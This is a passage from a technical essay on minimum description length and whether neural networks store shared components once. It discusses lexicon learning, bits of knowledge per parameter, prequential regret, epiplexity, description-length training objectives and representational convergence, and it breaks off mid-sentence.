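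| 3,600 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 3,800 | 42,000 | 40,000 |

When only two kinds of text use the component, the limit falls to 2,000 bits, half the component's size. With a hundred kinds, it rises to 3,960 bits. A widely used component can therefore be worth sharing even if each use requires a lot of adaptation.

The formula assumes that every kind of text needs extra bits to adapt the component. If one of the ten could use the component exactly as stored, without even needing bits to call it, only the other nine would need extra bits. At 3,800 bits per use, the total would then be 38,200, and sharing would give the shorter description after all. Near the limit, the result therefore depends on how one counts the bits.

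The number of bits needed to use a shared component will usually differ between kinds of text, so the shortest description may share it among only some of them. Suppose the component takes 4,000 bits to store, and eight kinds of text can use it for 100 extra bits each, but the other two need 4,500 extra bits each. Storing one copy for the eight and a separate copy for each of the other two takes 4,800 + 8,000 = 12,800 bits, while sharing one copy among all ten takes 13,800.

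A shared component may also predict each kind of text slightly worse than a specialised one, which lengthens the second part of the two-part code. This penalty grows with the amount of text. If ten kinds of text share the 4,000-bit component at 100 bits per use, sharing gives a shorter description as long as worse predictions add less than 3,500 bits per kind. A loss of 0.001 bits per token reaches that limit after 3.5 million tokens of each kind, which is very little by the standards of language models. With plenty of text, sharing shortens the description only if the adaptation removes nearly all of the misfit. With little text, a shared component may predict each kind better than a specialised one, because it learns from all ten kinds at once.

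### Lexicons that store each part once

Carl de Marcken's programs, described in *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* (1996), make this trade-off explicitly as they learn words from text without spaces. Their model is a lexicon, and they write the text as a series of codewords that point to entries in the lexicon. Longer entries are themselves made of codewords for shorter ones, down to single letters.

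His smallest example is the string "themanonthemoon".

| Lexicon | Bits for the lexicon | Bits for the text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters only | 0 | 42 | 42 |
| Letters and "the" | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Letters and the whole string | 44 | 4 | 48 |

The lexicon with "the" gives the shortest description. It saves two bits because the letter "m" gets a shorter codeword once "t", "h" and "e" are rarer. Storing "the" takes 12 bits and pointing to it twice takes 6, and this total of 18 is the same as spelling the word out twice in the first lexicon. Each new entry changes how many bits the others take, so de Marcken's programs can only estimate whether a candidate will shorten the description.

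He also gives a lexicon for "thecatinthehat" in which "cat" and "hat" share the part "at". It takes 62 bits in total, whereas the same kind of code for the letters alone takes 37. The words and their shared part are real, but in such a short text they save fewer bits than they take to store.

De Marcken's *Linguistic Structure as Composition and Perturbation* uses "blackbird" and "blackberry" to show that words can share more than spelling. Both entries point to "black" and inherit its sound and meaning. An entry can also add what its parts do not supply. The entry for "blackbird" must do this because not every black bird is a blackbird. De Marcken calls these additions perturbations, and they correspond to the adaptation in $a$.

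In one experiment, he gave the program 10,000 remarks by mothers to their children, each with a list of symbols for its meaning, and added 10 bits to the description length for every symbol written in the lexicon. The program acquired entries for "duck", "ducks", "theducks" and "duckdrink". It wrote the symbol for the animal only once, under "duck", and the other entries inherited it.

A rarely used entry has to save many bits per use to shorten the description. Suppose "water" and "melon" have codewords of 12 bits each, and "watermelon" would have one of 14. An entry for "watermelon" takes about 24 bits to store and saves 10 bits per use, so it shortens the description if the word appears at least three times. This is the sharing condition with $L = 24$, $a = 14$ and $k$ as the number of uses. If the word appeared only twice, the entry would have to save more than 12 bits per use. Rare entries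 also have longer codewords, so they save less per use.

De Marcken tested the method on the Brown corpus, a million words of American English, with spaces and punctuation removed. The resulting lexicon of 26,027 entries recovered 90.5% of the words, and most of the words it missed occurred only once. On a version with spaces and punctuation, the program compressed the text to 2.12 bits per character with the lexicon included, compared with 2.95 for gzip.

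Minimizing description length can recover much of the real structure of a text, but it also picks up other patterns. De Marcken expects any program that could learn "kicking the bucket" from the corpus to also store "scratching her nose", which occurs five times there. An entry is worth storing if it saves enough bits, whether or not it means anything. De Marcken also calls MDL "merely a heuristic", because the result depends on how one encodes the lexicon, and says that in practice it tends to choose models with too few parameters.

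### Why unrelated facts need separate storage

For a procedure such as addition, $k$ is large and $a$ is small, because the same steps work for invoices, timetables and physics problems. The MDL principle therefore predicts that the shortest description will store widely used procedures once. But when facts are unrelated, such as the years in which two museums opened, knowing one barely helps to describe the other. Their mutual information is close to zero, so a description of both must be nearly as long as separate descriptions of each put together.

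*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates how many bits it takes to store a company's founding year. General knowledge narrows the year to roughly 500 possibilities, and picking one of them takes about 9 bits. A better model can use fewer bits for working with dates, but it cannot derive the 9 bits that specify the year.

Facts still share some things. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, calculated how many bits a set of facts about invented people requires. In a simplified form that leaves out the people's names, with $N$ people, $K$ attributes, $D$ possible values for each attribute and $w$ bits to spell out a value, the total is about

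$$NK\log_2 D + KDw.$$

The first term is for the facts, each stored as a pointer into a list of possible values. The second is for the lists themselves, which the description needs only once. With 300 universities, a pointer takes $\log_2 300 \approx 8.2$ bits. If a university's name takes 100 bits to spell out, the list takes 30,000 bits, and pointers for a million people take 8.2 million. Spelling out the university for each person would take 100 million bits. Sharing the list saves most of those bits, but nothing can remove the 8.2 bits per person, because Allen-Zhu and Li chose the universities at random.

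In their main dataset, a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun together contain 47.6 bits of information. The texts also give the city where the person works, but this adds no bits because the employer determines the city. A model needs only one table of employers and their cities to fill in the work city for everyone.

Li looked for the difference between facts and procedures in real models by asking them 1,400 obscure factual questions. Across 93 open models, the logarithm of parameter count explained 91% of the variation in accuracy. Newer models were not measurably better than older ones of the same size. Li contrasts this with reasoning benchmarks, on which a 2026 model with 7 billion parameters can match a 2023 model with 70 billion. Developers seem to have found shorter ways to store procedures, but not obscure facts.

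This result partly reflects how Li chose the questions. Li excluded facts that a model could work out, and dropped questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which probably makes accuracy track size more closely. But these filters do not obviously explain why accuracy did not improve over time. Li also found that in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, the total number of parameters predicted factual accuracy better than the number in use ($R^2$ of 0.67 against 0.41). We would expect this if different facts are stored in different parameters.

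### How many bits a parameter holds

If unrelated facts need separate storage, the number of facts a network can hold should be proportional to its size. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by training GPT-2-style networks of 1 million to 500 million parameters on short biographies of up to 20 million invented people. They added up the loss on only the tokens that stated facts, then used it to calculate how many bits of fact a network must contain to predict those tokens as well as it did.

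After training on each fact 1,000 times, the networks stored up to about 2 bits per parameter, regardless of depth or width, and none exceeded 2.3. After further training, they could also use the facts to answer questions. At 2 bits per parameter, storing a name and six attributes for each of 10 million people, about 52 bits per person, takes about 260 million parameters.

Morris and colleagues trained small networks on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so that there was nothing to generalise from. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704, with no pattern that would allow a shorter description. They measured how much a network had stored by how many fewer bits were needed to encode the sequences with its help than without it. As they added training sequences, the stored amount rose and then levelled off. A network with 6.86 million parameters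 stopped at about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 36,000 complete sequences.

More recent measurements give different figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the experiment with random labels on another family of small transformers and found less than one bit per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, small sets of parameters that developers add to a finished model and train while keeping the original parameters fixed.

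| Source | What the network stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts, each presented 1,000 times | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts, each presented 100 times | 1 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts, after rounding parameters to 4 bits | 0.7 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences, 16-bit parameters | 3.5 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences, 32-bit parameters | 3.8 |
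| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78–0.83 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random sequences, in an adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B | at least 2.0 |

The amount a network can store per parameter depends on what it stores, how long it trains and how precise its parameters are. Each figure is at best a lower limit, because the network might store more with longer or better training. But within each family of networks trained from scratch, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

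The experiments with random data show that a network's storage is finite, but they cannot show whether real facts are compressible, because the researchers deliberately made the data incompressible. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token. It can therefore memorise only a tiny part of its training text, so most of its success at prediction has to come from structure that many passages share.

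In experiments with real text, Morris and colleagues found that networks began to predict unseen passages better once the training set held more bits than they could store. One theory they give is that a network that can no longer memorise every passage must share information between passages. They measured losses and stored bits but not the components inside the networks, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

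### Partial overlap and unpaid costs

The sharing condition applies to each component separately, so it does not imply that all abilities rest on one common core. Suppose that coding and mathematics both need a component for tracking names, mathematics and chess both need one for searching through possibilities, and coding and chess both need one for following a changing state. If each component takes 4,000 bits and each use of a shared component takes 100, three shared components take 12,600 bits and six separate copies take 24,000. Sharing nearly halves the length, even though no component serves all three abilities. The shortest description of a large body of text could contain many such partly shared components, along with a great deal of material used in only one place.

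Ordinary training also minimises only the second part of the two-part code, the length of the data given the model, so storing a component twice does not directly increase the training loss. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) adds the length of the model to the training objective.

Duplicates do indirectly limit a full network, because they take up space that could have held something else. Nine unnecessary copies of a 4,000-bit component take up 36,000 bits, enough for the attributes of about 750 of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people. But they estimate that a network with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, nearly 400,000 times as much. The network would have to store ten copies each of about 100,000 components this size to lose a quarter of its capacity.

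## Whether gradient training finds short, shared descriptions

The loss at the end of training doesn't include the model's size, so it doesn't penalise duplicate components. The main reply is that the loss added up over a whole training run already includes the information the model had to learn.

### The area under the loss curve

The reply relies on the prequential code, which does not include the model's parameters. In the version that *A compression perspective on curriculum learning* describes, Alice sends Bob a training script with a fixed random seed, so both start from the same untrained network. Alice encodes the first block of text with that network. Bob decodes it, and both train on it in the same way, so their networks stay identical. They use the improved network for the second block and repeat the process until Bob has both the full text and the trained network.

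A language model that goes through its training text once predicts each batch before training on it, so its losses on successive batches add up to the length of the prequential code, not counting the short training script. On a graph of loss against tokens seen, this total is the area under the curve. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) estimates the trained model's description length as the part of that area above the final loss.

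This way of counting gives large networks far shorter descriptions than listing their parameters does. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, applied it to MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Without a model, the labels take $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits each, or about 199,000 bits in total. With a prequential code, they took 4,100 bits, and the network used classified 99.5% of new images correctly.

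A small example shows how sharing could shorten the encoding. A text has four blocks of 1,000 tokens, alternating between program code and mathematical proofs, and uses a vocabulary of 32 tokens. An untrained network needs 5 bits per token. The only skill to learn is tracking names, which saves 1 bit per token. One network learns this skill separately for each subject, while a second network has a shared component that needs only a little adaptation for proofs.

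| Block | Text | Separate components, bits per token | Shared component, bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Code | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | Proofs | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| 3 | Code | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | Proofs | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Total bits | | 18,000 | 17,200 |

After training, both networks have the same loss, 4.0 bits per token, and encode all four blocks in 16,000 bits. During training, the network with separate components needed 2,000 bits more than that, while the network with a shared component needed 1,200 more. The 800-bit difference comes from the second block, where the shared component had already learned something from code that helped with proofs.

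So learning the same thing twice adds to the area under the curve, but training doesn't necessarily minimise this extra area. Each step of gradient descent lowers the loss on the current batch, and no step compares the areas of two possible runs. Developers do compare them, in effect, when they choose architectures and learning rates that make the loss fall quickly. This creates some indirect pressure towards networks that learn from all their text at once.

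The area under the loss curve also misses one kind of duplication. If a network kept its name-tracking component in ten places, and every passage with names in it updated all ten, its loss would fall as fast as with one copy. The prequential code measures how much the network has to learn from the text, regardless of how many copies it stores. This may be enough for explaining correlated abilities, which depend on whether practice in one subject helps another. But the claim that networks store common structure only once needs other evidence.

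### Prequential regret

Yang and colleagues call the extra cost of learning the prequential regret:

$$R = L_{\text{preq}} - \hat{L},$$

where $L_{\text{preq}}$ is the length of the prequential code and $\hat{L}$ is the number of bits the final network needs for the same data. In the example, the regrets are 2,000 and 1,200 bits.

Blier and Ollivier had argued informally that the prequential code must contain a description of the trained network, because the receiver ends up with one. But every bit of the message encodes data, so it was unclear what sort of description this was. For training without any randomness, Yang and colleagues prove that

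$$\mathbb{E}[R] \ge H(\theta \mid X).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the final parameters and $X$ for the training inputs. The right-hand side is the average number of bits needed to identify the parameters, using a code designed for the networks this training procedure produces. If training involves chance, such as a random order of batches, the bound covers only the information the parameters carry about the labels.

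The theorem assumes that the trained network gives the training labels at least as much probability as one could assign them from its parameters alone. This assumption fails for networks that fit their data badly and for networks that memorise it so strongly that the parameters reveal the labels. Yang and colleagues can't check the assumption directly for realistic networks.

Whether low regret implies sharing depends on the choice of code. If a training procedure always built a certain component twice, a code designed for that procedure would need no extra bits for the second copy. Low regret is therefore compatible with a network full of predictable duplicates.

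Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and 99 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. They varied depth, batch size, random seed and two methods of preventing overfitting. They split each training set into 40 blocks of growing size, added up the loss on each new block, and subtracted the final network's loss on the whole set. They compared this difference, called the regret, with the generalization gap, which is the difference between a network's performance on new images and on its training images.

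On CIFAR-10 the correlation was 0.92 for both the gap in loss and the gap in classification errors. An earlier measure, which estimates how much information the parameters hold about the training set, had correlations of 0.25 and 0.08, respectively. The correlations on CIFAR-100 also exceeded 0.9. Three CIFAR-100 networks had negative regret, which can't be a description length, because they fit their training data so badly that the theorem's assumption failed.

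Part of this agreement probably follows from how the regret is defined. The prequential code adds up the network's losses on images it has not yet trained on, and the regret subtracts its loss on images it has trained on. The regret per image is therefore a kind of generalization gap averaged over the training run, so we should expect it to track the gap at the end.

All of these networks classify images. Yang and colleagues leave language models to future work, and they note that their assumption that the network eventually fits nearly all its training data is harder to justify for large-scale pretraining. The results support a link between efficient learning and good generalization, but the experiments don't measure whether one component serves several tasks.

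### Structure that a limited learner can extract

Low regret isn't always a good sign. A network trained on pure noise also has low regret, because its loss never falls and there is no area between its loss curve and its final loss. Judging what a network could learn from some data requires separating the learnable structure from the randomness, and that division depends on the learner. For example, a good random-number generator is a short program, but no learner with realistic computing power can find the pattern in its output.

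Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build this limit into the two-part code. They consider only programs that can calculate probabilities for the data $X$ within a time limit $T$, and pick the one with the shortest total description:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}.$$

The length of that program, $|P^*|$, is the epiplexity of the data, and the second term is its time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity is the information in the data that a limited learner can capture in a model, and time-bounded entropy is the information that still looks random to that learner. A string of coin flips has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, while the string 010101… has very little of either.

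Finzi and colleagues illustrate the difference with rows of 64 cells, each on or off, that a fixed rule updates 48 times. They trained language models to predict the final row from the first under three rules, all about equally short to write down. The first rule produced repeating patterns, and the models quickly learned everything there was to learn. The second produced results that looked random, and the loss never fell. The third produced moving shapes that collide in regular ways. With this rule, the loss kept falling slowly as the models learned more, and the epiplexity was high.

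Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from neural networks in two ways. The easy way is to take the area under the loss curve above the final loss. They say that this is not rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another, and because the program whose length it estimates might not run within the time limit. The other way, requential coding, trains a student network on synthetic text from a teacher network. The sender has to pay only for the differences between the two networks' predictions,

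$$|P| \approx \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\left(P_i^{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, P_i^{\text{student}}\right),$$

where KL is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The randomness of the text then costs nothing. The first method usually gives figures several times larger, but the two mostly rank datasets in a similar order.

The easy estimate also has a convenient formula. If the loss falls with the number of training tokens $d$ as $E + (d/D_0)^{-\beta}$, where $E$, $D_0$ and $\beta$ are constants for the kind of data, then the area above the final loss after $D$ tokens is

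$$\int_0^D \left[\left(\frac{d}{D_0}\right)^{-\beta} - \left(\frac{D}{D_0}\right)^{-\beta}\right] \mathrm{d}d = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\, D_0^{\beta}\, D^{1-\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.3$, a model learns about five times as much structure from ten times as much text. It can therefore keep learning a lot even when its loss curve looks almost flat.

Finzi and colleagues then tested whether models trained on data with more epiplexity transfer better to new tasks. They trained transformers on records of chess games in two formats. One gave the moves followed by the final position, which is easily computed from the moves. The other gave the final position first, so the model had to infer moves that could have led to it. The second format was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, models trained on the two formats did about equally well at chess puzzles, but those trained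 on the second were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

Finzi and colleagues found a similar ordering among kinds of data. With equal computing power, web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess and then small images, where over 99% of the information was random detail. This fits the common experience that pretraining on text helps with more kinds of task than pretraining on images. The comparison is loose because text and images differ in many other ways, and Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee transfer to any particular task.

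The chess result doesn't fit well with a simple version of the compression argument, because the format that gave better transfer needed a longer model and left a higher loss. Having more structure to learn seems to have helped. It could still be true that, for given data, the shorter description transfers better, but neither estimate of epiplexity tests this. The estimates also don't give developers a way to train for shorter descriptions. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither provides a low-compute signal for each batch that gradient descent could follow.

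### Training on description length directly

If the indirect pressure is weak, one could add the model's description length to the training objective so that the optimizer minimizes it directly. Researchers have tried this on small problems, and the results suggest that short descriptions are harder to find than to define.

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, prove that suitable objectives exist for transformers. As the network's size and running time grow, the best value of such an objective comes within a fixed number of bits of the best possible two-part code, for any dataset. They then build a version that works with gradient descent. In this version, a parameter takes few bits to describe if its value is close to one of a few values that many parameters share, or if the network does not need it precisely.

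Shaw and colleagues tested this objective on parity, the task of saying whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. They used a compiler to write a short solution directly into a transformer's parameters, then compared it with transformers that started from random parameters, as networks normally do. The last column gives accuracy on strings longer than those in training, where guessing would score 50%.

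| Starting parameters | Objective | Bits for the model | Bits for the training labels | Training accuracy | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | not measured | 25 | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Hand-built | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The hand-built solution scores much better on the objective and is over 3,000 times shorter than the one training found, so the failure lies in the search. In a simpler network, Shaw and colleagues traced the problem to the set of shared values. Training merged them into a single broad cluster, while the good solution had several narrow ones.

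Parity is an unusually hard case because knowing all but one of the digits doesn't help in guessing the answer, so gradient descent has few partial solutions to improve on. Many regularities in text improve a model's predictions even when it has only partly learned them, and training on text may get closer to short solutions. Still, all the transformers in the table got every training example right, so their training accuracy could not have shown which one had found the rule.

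Abudy and colleagues avoided the search problem by starting from networks that already solved their tasks perfectly. They used small recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time, and artificial languages such as matched brackets, nested sums and a tiny fragment of English. A genetic algorithm then altered the networks at random and kept the ones that scored better on one of four objectives. The first was description length, the second and third (L1 and L2) added a standard penalty on large parameters to the ordinary loss, and the fourth was the ordinary loss alone, with a cap on the network's size.

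The table gives the size of the resulting networks in bits. The percentages show how far their loss on a test set was from the best possible.

| Language | Starting network | Description length | L1 penalty | L2 penalty | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of brackets | 579 | 327 (2.0%) | 1,629 (16.1%) | 2,248 (21.3%) | 1,757 (12.5%) |
| Nested sums | 967 | 431 (−0.4%) | 1,268 (1.0%) | 1,200 (1.4%) | 3,004 (7.0%) |
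| Fragment of English | 870 | 414 (2.0%) | 1,215 (12.6%) | 1,330 (21.0%) | 2,625 (39.4%) |

Under the description-length objective, the networks shrank to about half their size and stayed close to perfect. The other objectives led the search away from perfect solutions to larger networks that fitted chance patterns in the training data. A penalty on large parameters is a poor substitute for a penalty on description length, because a small number can still take many digits to write. In the code that Abudy and colleagues use, 0.02234 has a much longer description than 1/10.

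They also ran gradient descent from the perfect solutions for the three simplest languages, with either the standard penalties or none, and the networks again drifted away and got worse on the test set. They could not run it with description length, because the length of a fraction changes in jumps, which gradient descent can't handle. Their claim that the benefit does not depend on the optimizer therefore rests only on genetic search. Shaw and colleagues' smoother objective was meant for gradient descent, but the optimizer got stuck when they used it.

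The drift in these experiments came from overfitting small training sets. A language model that is trained on most of its text only once is much less likely to overfit, so the same drift may not occur in pretraining. But if ordinary training had a strong built-in preference for short descriptions, we would expect a model that starts near a short description to at least stay near it.

### Good outputs from tangled internals

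Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2025 that something like this is common. Under their "fractured entangled representation" hypothesis, a network can give good outputs even when it handles one idea in several unconnected places (a fractured representation) and parts that should work independently interfere with each other (an entangled one).

It is easy to construct a case where the output hides the difference. A network receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and has to return $2x$. One solution computes $h = x$ and returns $2h$. Another computes

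$$h_1 = 5x + 3y, \qquad h_2 = 3x + 3y,$$

and returns $h_1 - h_2$, which is also $2x$. The second solution takes more bits to state and carries $y$ along for no reason, but the two have exactly the same loss on every input. The difference appears when further training changes something. If the weight on $h$ in the first network rises by 10%, it returns $2.2x$. If the weight on $h_1$ in the second rises by 10%, it returns $2.5x + 0.3y$, and a number that should have no effect now changes the answer.

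Fracture and entanglement would have opposite effects on how closely abilities are linked. In a fractured network, training on code might not improve proofs, because each ability has its own version of the relevant component. In an entangled network, training on code might disrupt proofs even though the two share nothing useful. Developers would then find it hard to change one ability alone, as the compression argument predicts, but compression would not be the cause. Side effects of targeted training are therefore not enough to show that abilities rely on shared structure.

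The parity experiment is consistent with the hypothesis, since the trained transformers answered perfectly in training with parameters that took millions of bits to describe. But Shaw and colleagues measured only the length of the descriptions, and a long description need not be fractured. Such tangles would probably depend on chance details of each training run, so the hypothesis is less plausible for components that separately trained networks share.

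### Does limited capacity force sharing?

The compression argument could also work without any preference for short descriptions. A network may share components because it has run out of capacity, as Morris and colleagues conjectured. If so, a larger network trained on the same text should share less, and its abilities should be easier to separate.

The available evidence is indirect, but it suggests that networks do not fill spare capacity with separately learned copies. If they did, we would expect larger networks to need longer descriptions. *Requential Coding* (2026) reports that, at the same loss, larger networks compress to much smaller sizes than small ones.

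This doesn't settle whether components are shared, because a network with a short description can still contain many copies of the same component. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, also have short codes, even though each member presumably has its own version of most components. Large networks could likewise contain many duplicates that add little to the description length because they all come from the same data and training procedure.

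A direct test would be to train networks of several sizes on the same text, find the components that track names in code, disable them, and measure how much worse each network gets at proofs. If limited capacity forces sharing, the drop should be smaller in larger networks. The comparison would have to account for larger networks being better at both code and proofs.

Tight limits don't always favour short descriptions. Finzi and colleagues found an example with the rule that produces colliding shapes. The shortest solution is to apply the rule step by step, but this takes a lot of computation. Models with too little computing power had to learn a growing catalogue of shapes and collisions, which is a longer description. Above a certain amount of computation, a model that could work through the intermediate steps became the better choice, and the description length dropped abruptly. This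 limit was on computation, while the capacity argument concerns storage. A language model has limits on both, so it may have to learn many special procedures if it lacks the computation to run one general procedure.

Limited data seems a more promising source of pressure than limited capacity. In the four-block example, the shared component's head start doesn't depend on the network's capacity, and it should matter most for subjects with little text of their own. If this is right, large networks should still share components between a common subject and a rare one, but be less likely to share them between two common ones.

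### Long contexts as an alternative to storage

A model also doesn't have to store information in its parameters if it can read that information in its context. If a long document explains a topic on its first page, the model can use that page to predict the rest. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) argue in *Information Abundance Paradox* that training on long contexts can therefore reduce how much the model stores in its parameters.

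Their theoretical result is simple. Let $\mathcal{I}_k(\rho)$ be the least information about a task that the parameters must hold for the model's average error to be at most $\rho$, when it can see $k$ tokens of context. For any longer context $m$,

$$\mathcal{I}_m(\rho) \le \mathcal{I}_k(\rho),$$

because a model with the longer context can always ignore the extra tokens. The result says that a model could get by with less in its parameters, and leaves open whether training takes that option.

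Uzunoglu and colleagues trained networks of four sizes, from 20 million to 750 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of long books, and at each size varied only the context length. Scores on language-understanding tests and on multiple-choice questions without supporting documents rose until the context reached about 2,048 tokens and then fell. For general text prediction, the best length was about 8,192 tokens. The pattern was the same at all four sizes, so extra capacity did not remove it. Part of the decline may instead arise because the test questions are much shorter than the longest training contexts, as the researchers found signs that the best training length depends partly on the length of the test items.

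A second experiment fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on questions about health, economics, law and psychology. To control for length, every question came with eight documents, and the number on the right subject varied. Models trained with relevant documents did better when the test included helpful documents, but they did worse with no documents and were more easily misled by documents that supported a wrong answer.

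With relevant context, the training updates also became relatively larger in the attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and relatively smaller in the feed-forward layers, which researchers often associate with stored knowledge. When Uzunoglu and colleagues trained only the feed-forward layers, the models performed better without documents, whereas training only the attention layers made them rely more on the documents.

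The shift happens only with some tasks. In small networks trained on artificial problems, longer contexts made the models rely more on worked examples for simple operations on bits and strings. Reliance barely increased for a letter-substitution cipher and did not increase for single-digit arithmetic. The models seem to rely on the context when that is easier to learn.

The compression argument depends on what kind of structure leaves the parameters. Facts are the obvious candidates, since a model can often copy them from the context. The machinery for finding and using information in the context has to stay in the parameters, and it serves every subject. Long-context training might therefore leave a model with less specialised knowledge and a larger proportion of shared components, which would make its abilities more closely linked. Uzunoglu and colleagues did not measure this, and their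 largest pretrained network is far smaller than current language models.

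## Whether separately trained networks arrive at the same representations

If predicting many kinds of text pushes training towards one particular set of representations, networks that different developers train separately should end up with similar ones. They should differ if each network instead settles into its own mix of duplicated and interfering parts. Researchers can therefore test the compression argument by comparing finished networks, and they can do this with large models, whereas most experiments on short descriptions used small ones.

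### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A photograph of a dog and a sentence about it derive from the same dog, so an image model and a language model should represent it in increasingly similar ways as they improve. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Quanta Magazine (2026) traces the paper to early 2023, when researchers knew that larger networks trained on more data got better at many different tasks but didn't know why.

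Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. One is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. If each new task ruled out half of the remaining candidates, ten tasks would leave about one in a thousand. This argument isn't about compression, because it depends on what a representation can do, not on how many bits it takes to describe.

Another reason is capacity. If a best representation exists, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it, so large networks should converge on it while small ones reach different approximations. This reason doesn't involve compression either, and it fits poorly with the idea that networks share components because their capacity is limited. If limited capacity were the only pressure, larger networks would be freer to differ.

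Only the remaining argument, simplicity, relies on something like compression. A large network can fit the same data in more ways than a small one, so something has to keep separately trained large networks from fitting it differently. Huh and colleagues suggest that deep networks are biased toward simple fits, and that this bias grows with size. The evidence for this bias is mixed, as the experiments on parity and artificial languages showed.

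They also work out what the common representation could be in an idealised world, where every event produces exactly one image and one caption. A network learns to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. Its best representation $f$ gives two observations $a$ and $b$ the similarity

$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c,$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that they occur together and $c$ is a constant. Using logarithms to base 2, a pair that occurs together eight times as often as chance predicts gets a similarity of $3 + c$. Because images and captions match one to one, the probabilities are the same for both, and an image network and a text network arrive at the same similarities.

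Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't strictly cover such cases. *Reality and Practice* accepts the evidence of convergence but objects to the word "reality", since the formula describes only which observations occur together in the data. The compression argument doesn't depend on that word, because it requires only that the data contain structure that many tasks use.

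### Counting shared neighbours

Two networks may have different numbers of internal units, and a unit in one has no obvious counterpart in the other. Researchers therefore compare relations between inputs. Huh and colleagues take each input, list its $k$ nearest neighbours in each network, and count how many appear on both lists. For $n$ inputs, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k},$$

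where $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the two lists for input $i$. To compare an image model with a language model, they give one the pictures and the other the captions.

In this example, each model places five items along a line, and $k$ is 2.

| Item | Position in image model | Position in language model | Nearest two in image model | Nearest two in language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
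| Husky | 0 | 0 | wolf, sheep | wolf, sheep | 2 |
| Wolf | 1 | 1 | husky, sheep | husky, sheep | 2 |
| Sheep | 3 | 6 | wolf, husky | barn, tractor | 0 |
| Barn | 7 | 7 | tractor, sheep | sheep, tractor | 2 |
| Tractor | 9 | 9 | barn, sheep | barn, sheep | 2 |

The score is 0.8 because the models share 8 of 10 neighbours. The measure ignores distances, so the husky counts as a perfect match even though the sheep is twice as far from it in the language model. Unrelated models would score $k/(n-1)$ on average, which is 0.5 here. With 10 neighbours among 1,024 items, they would score about 0.01.

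### The original results

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 image models and grouped them by how many of 19 test tasks each could solve. The models that solved more tasks had more similar representations. The training data may explain part of this pattern. Most of the 78 were small networks trained on a wide variety of real and synthetic image collections, and those trained on realistic images probably did better and also had more in common.

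They then compared image models with language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, with $k=10$. They scored every pairing of a layer in one model with a layer in the other and kept the highest score. Language models with lower bits per byte matched the image models better, and the relationship was roughly linear. Language models that matched the image model DINOv2 more closely also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

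However, the highest scores reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, meaning that the two models shared an average of 1.6 of ten neighbours, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is mostly noise or reflects major differences.

### Neighbours match better than distances

Later work has disputed both how this similarity is measured and what it means. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models can look more similar for purely statistical reasons. Some measures, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), compare the similarities between all pairs of inputs at once. On these measures, the score expected by chance rises with the number of units per layer. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, such as 768 for a 24-layer model and a 32-layer model, so the best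 pair scores higher by chance.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and repeated the whole search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they had a threshold $c$ that unrelated models would rarely exceed. They then rescaled the real score $s$ to

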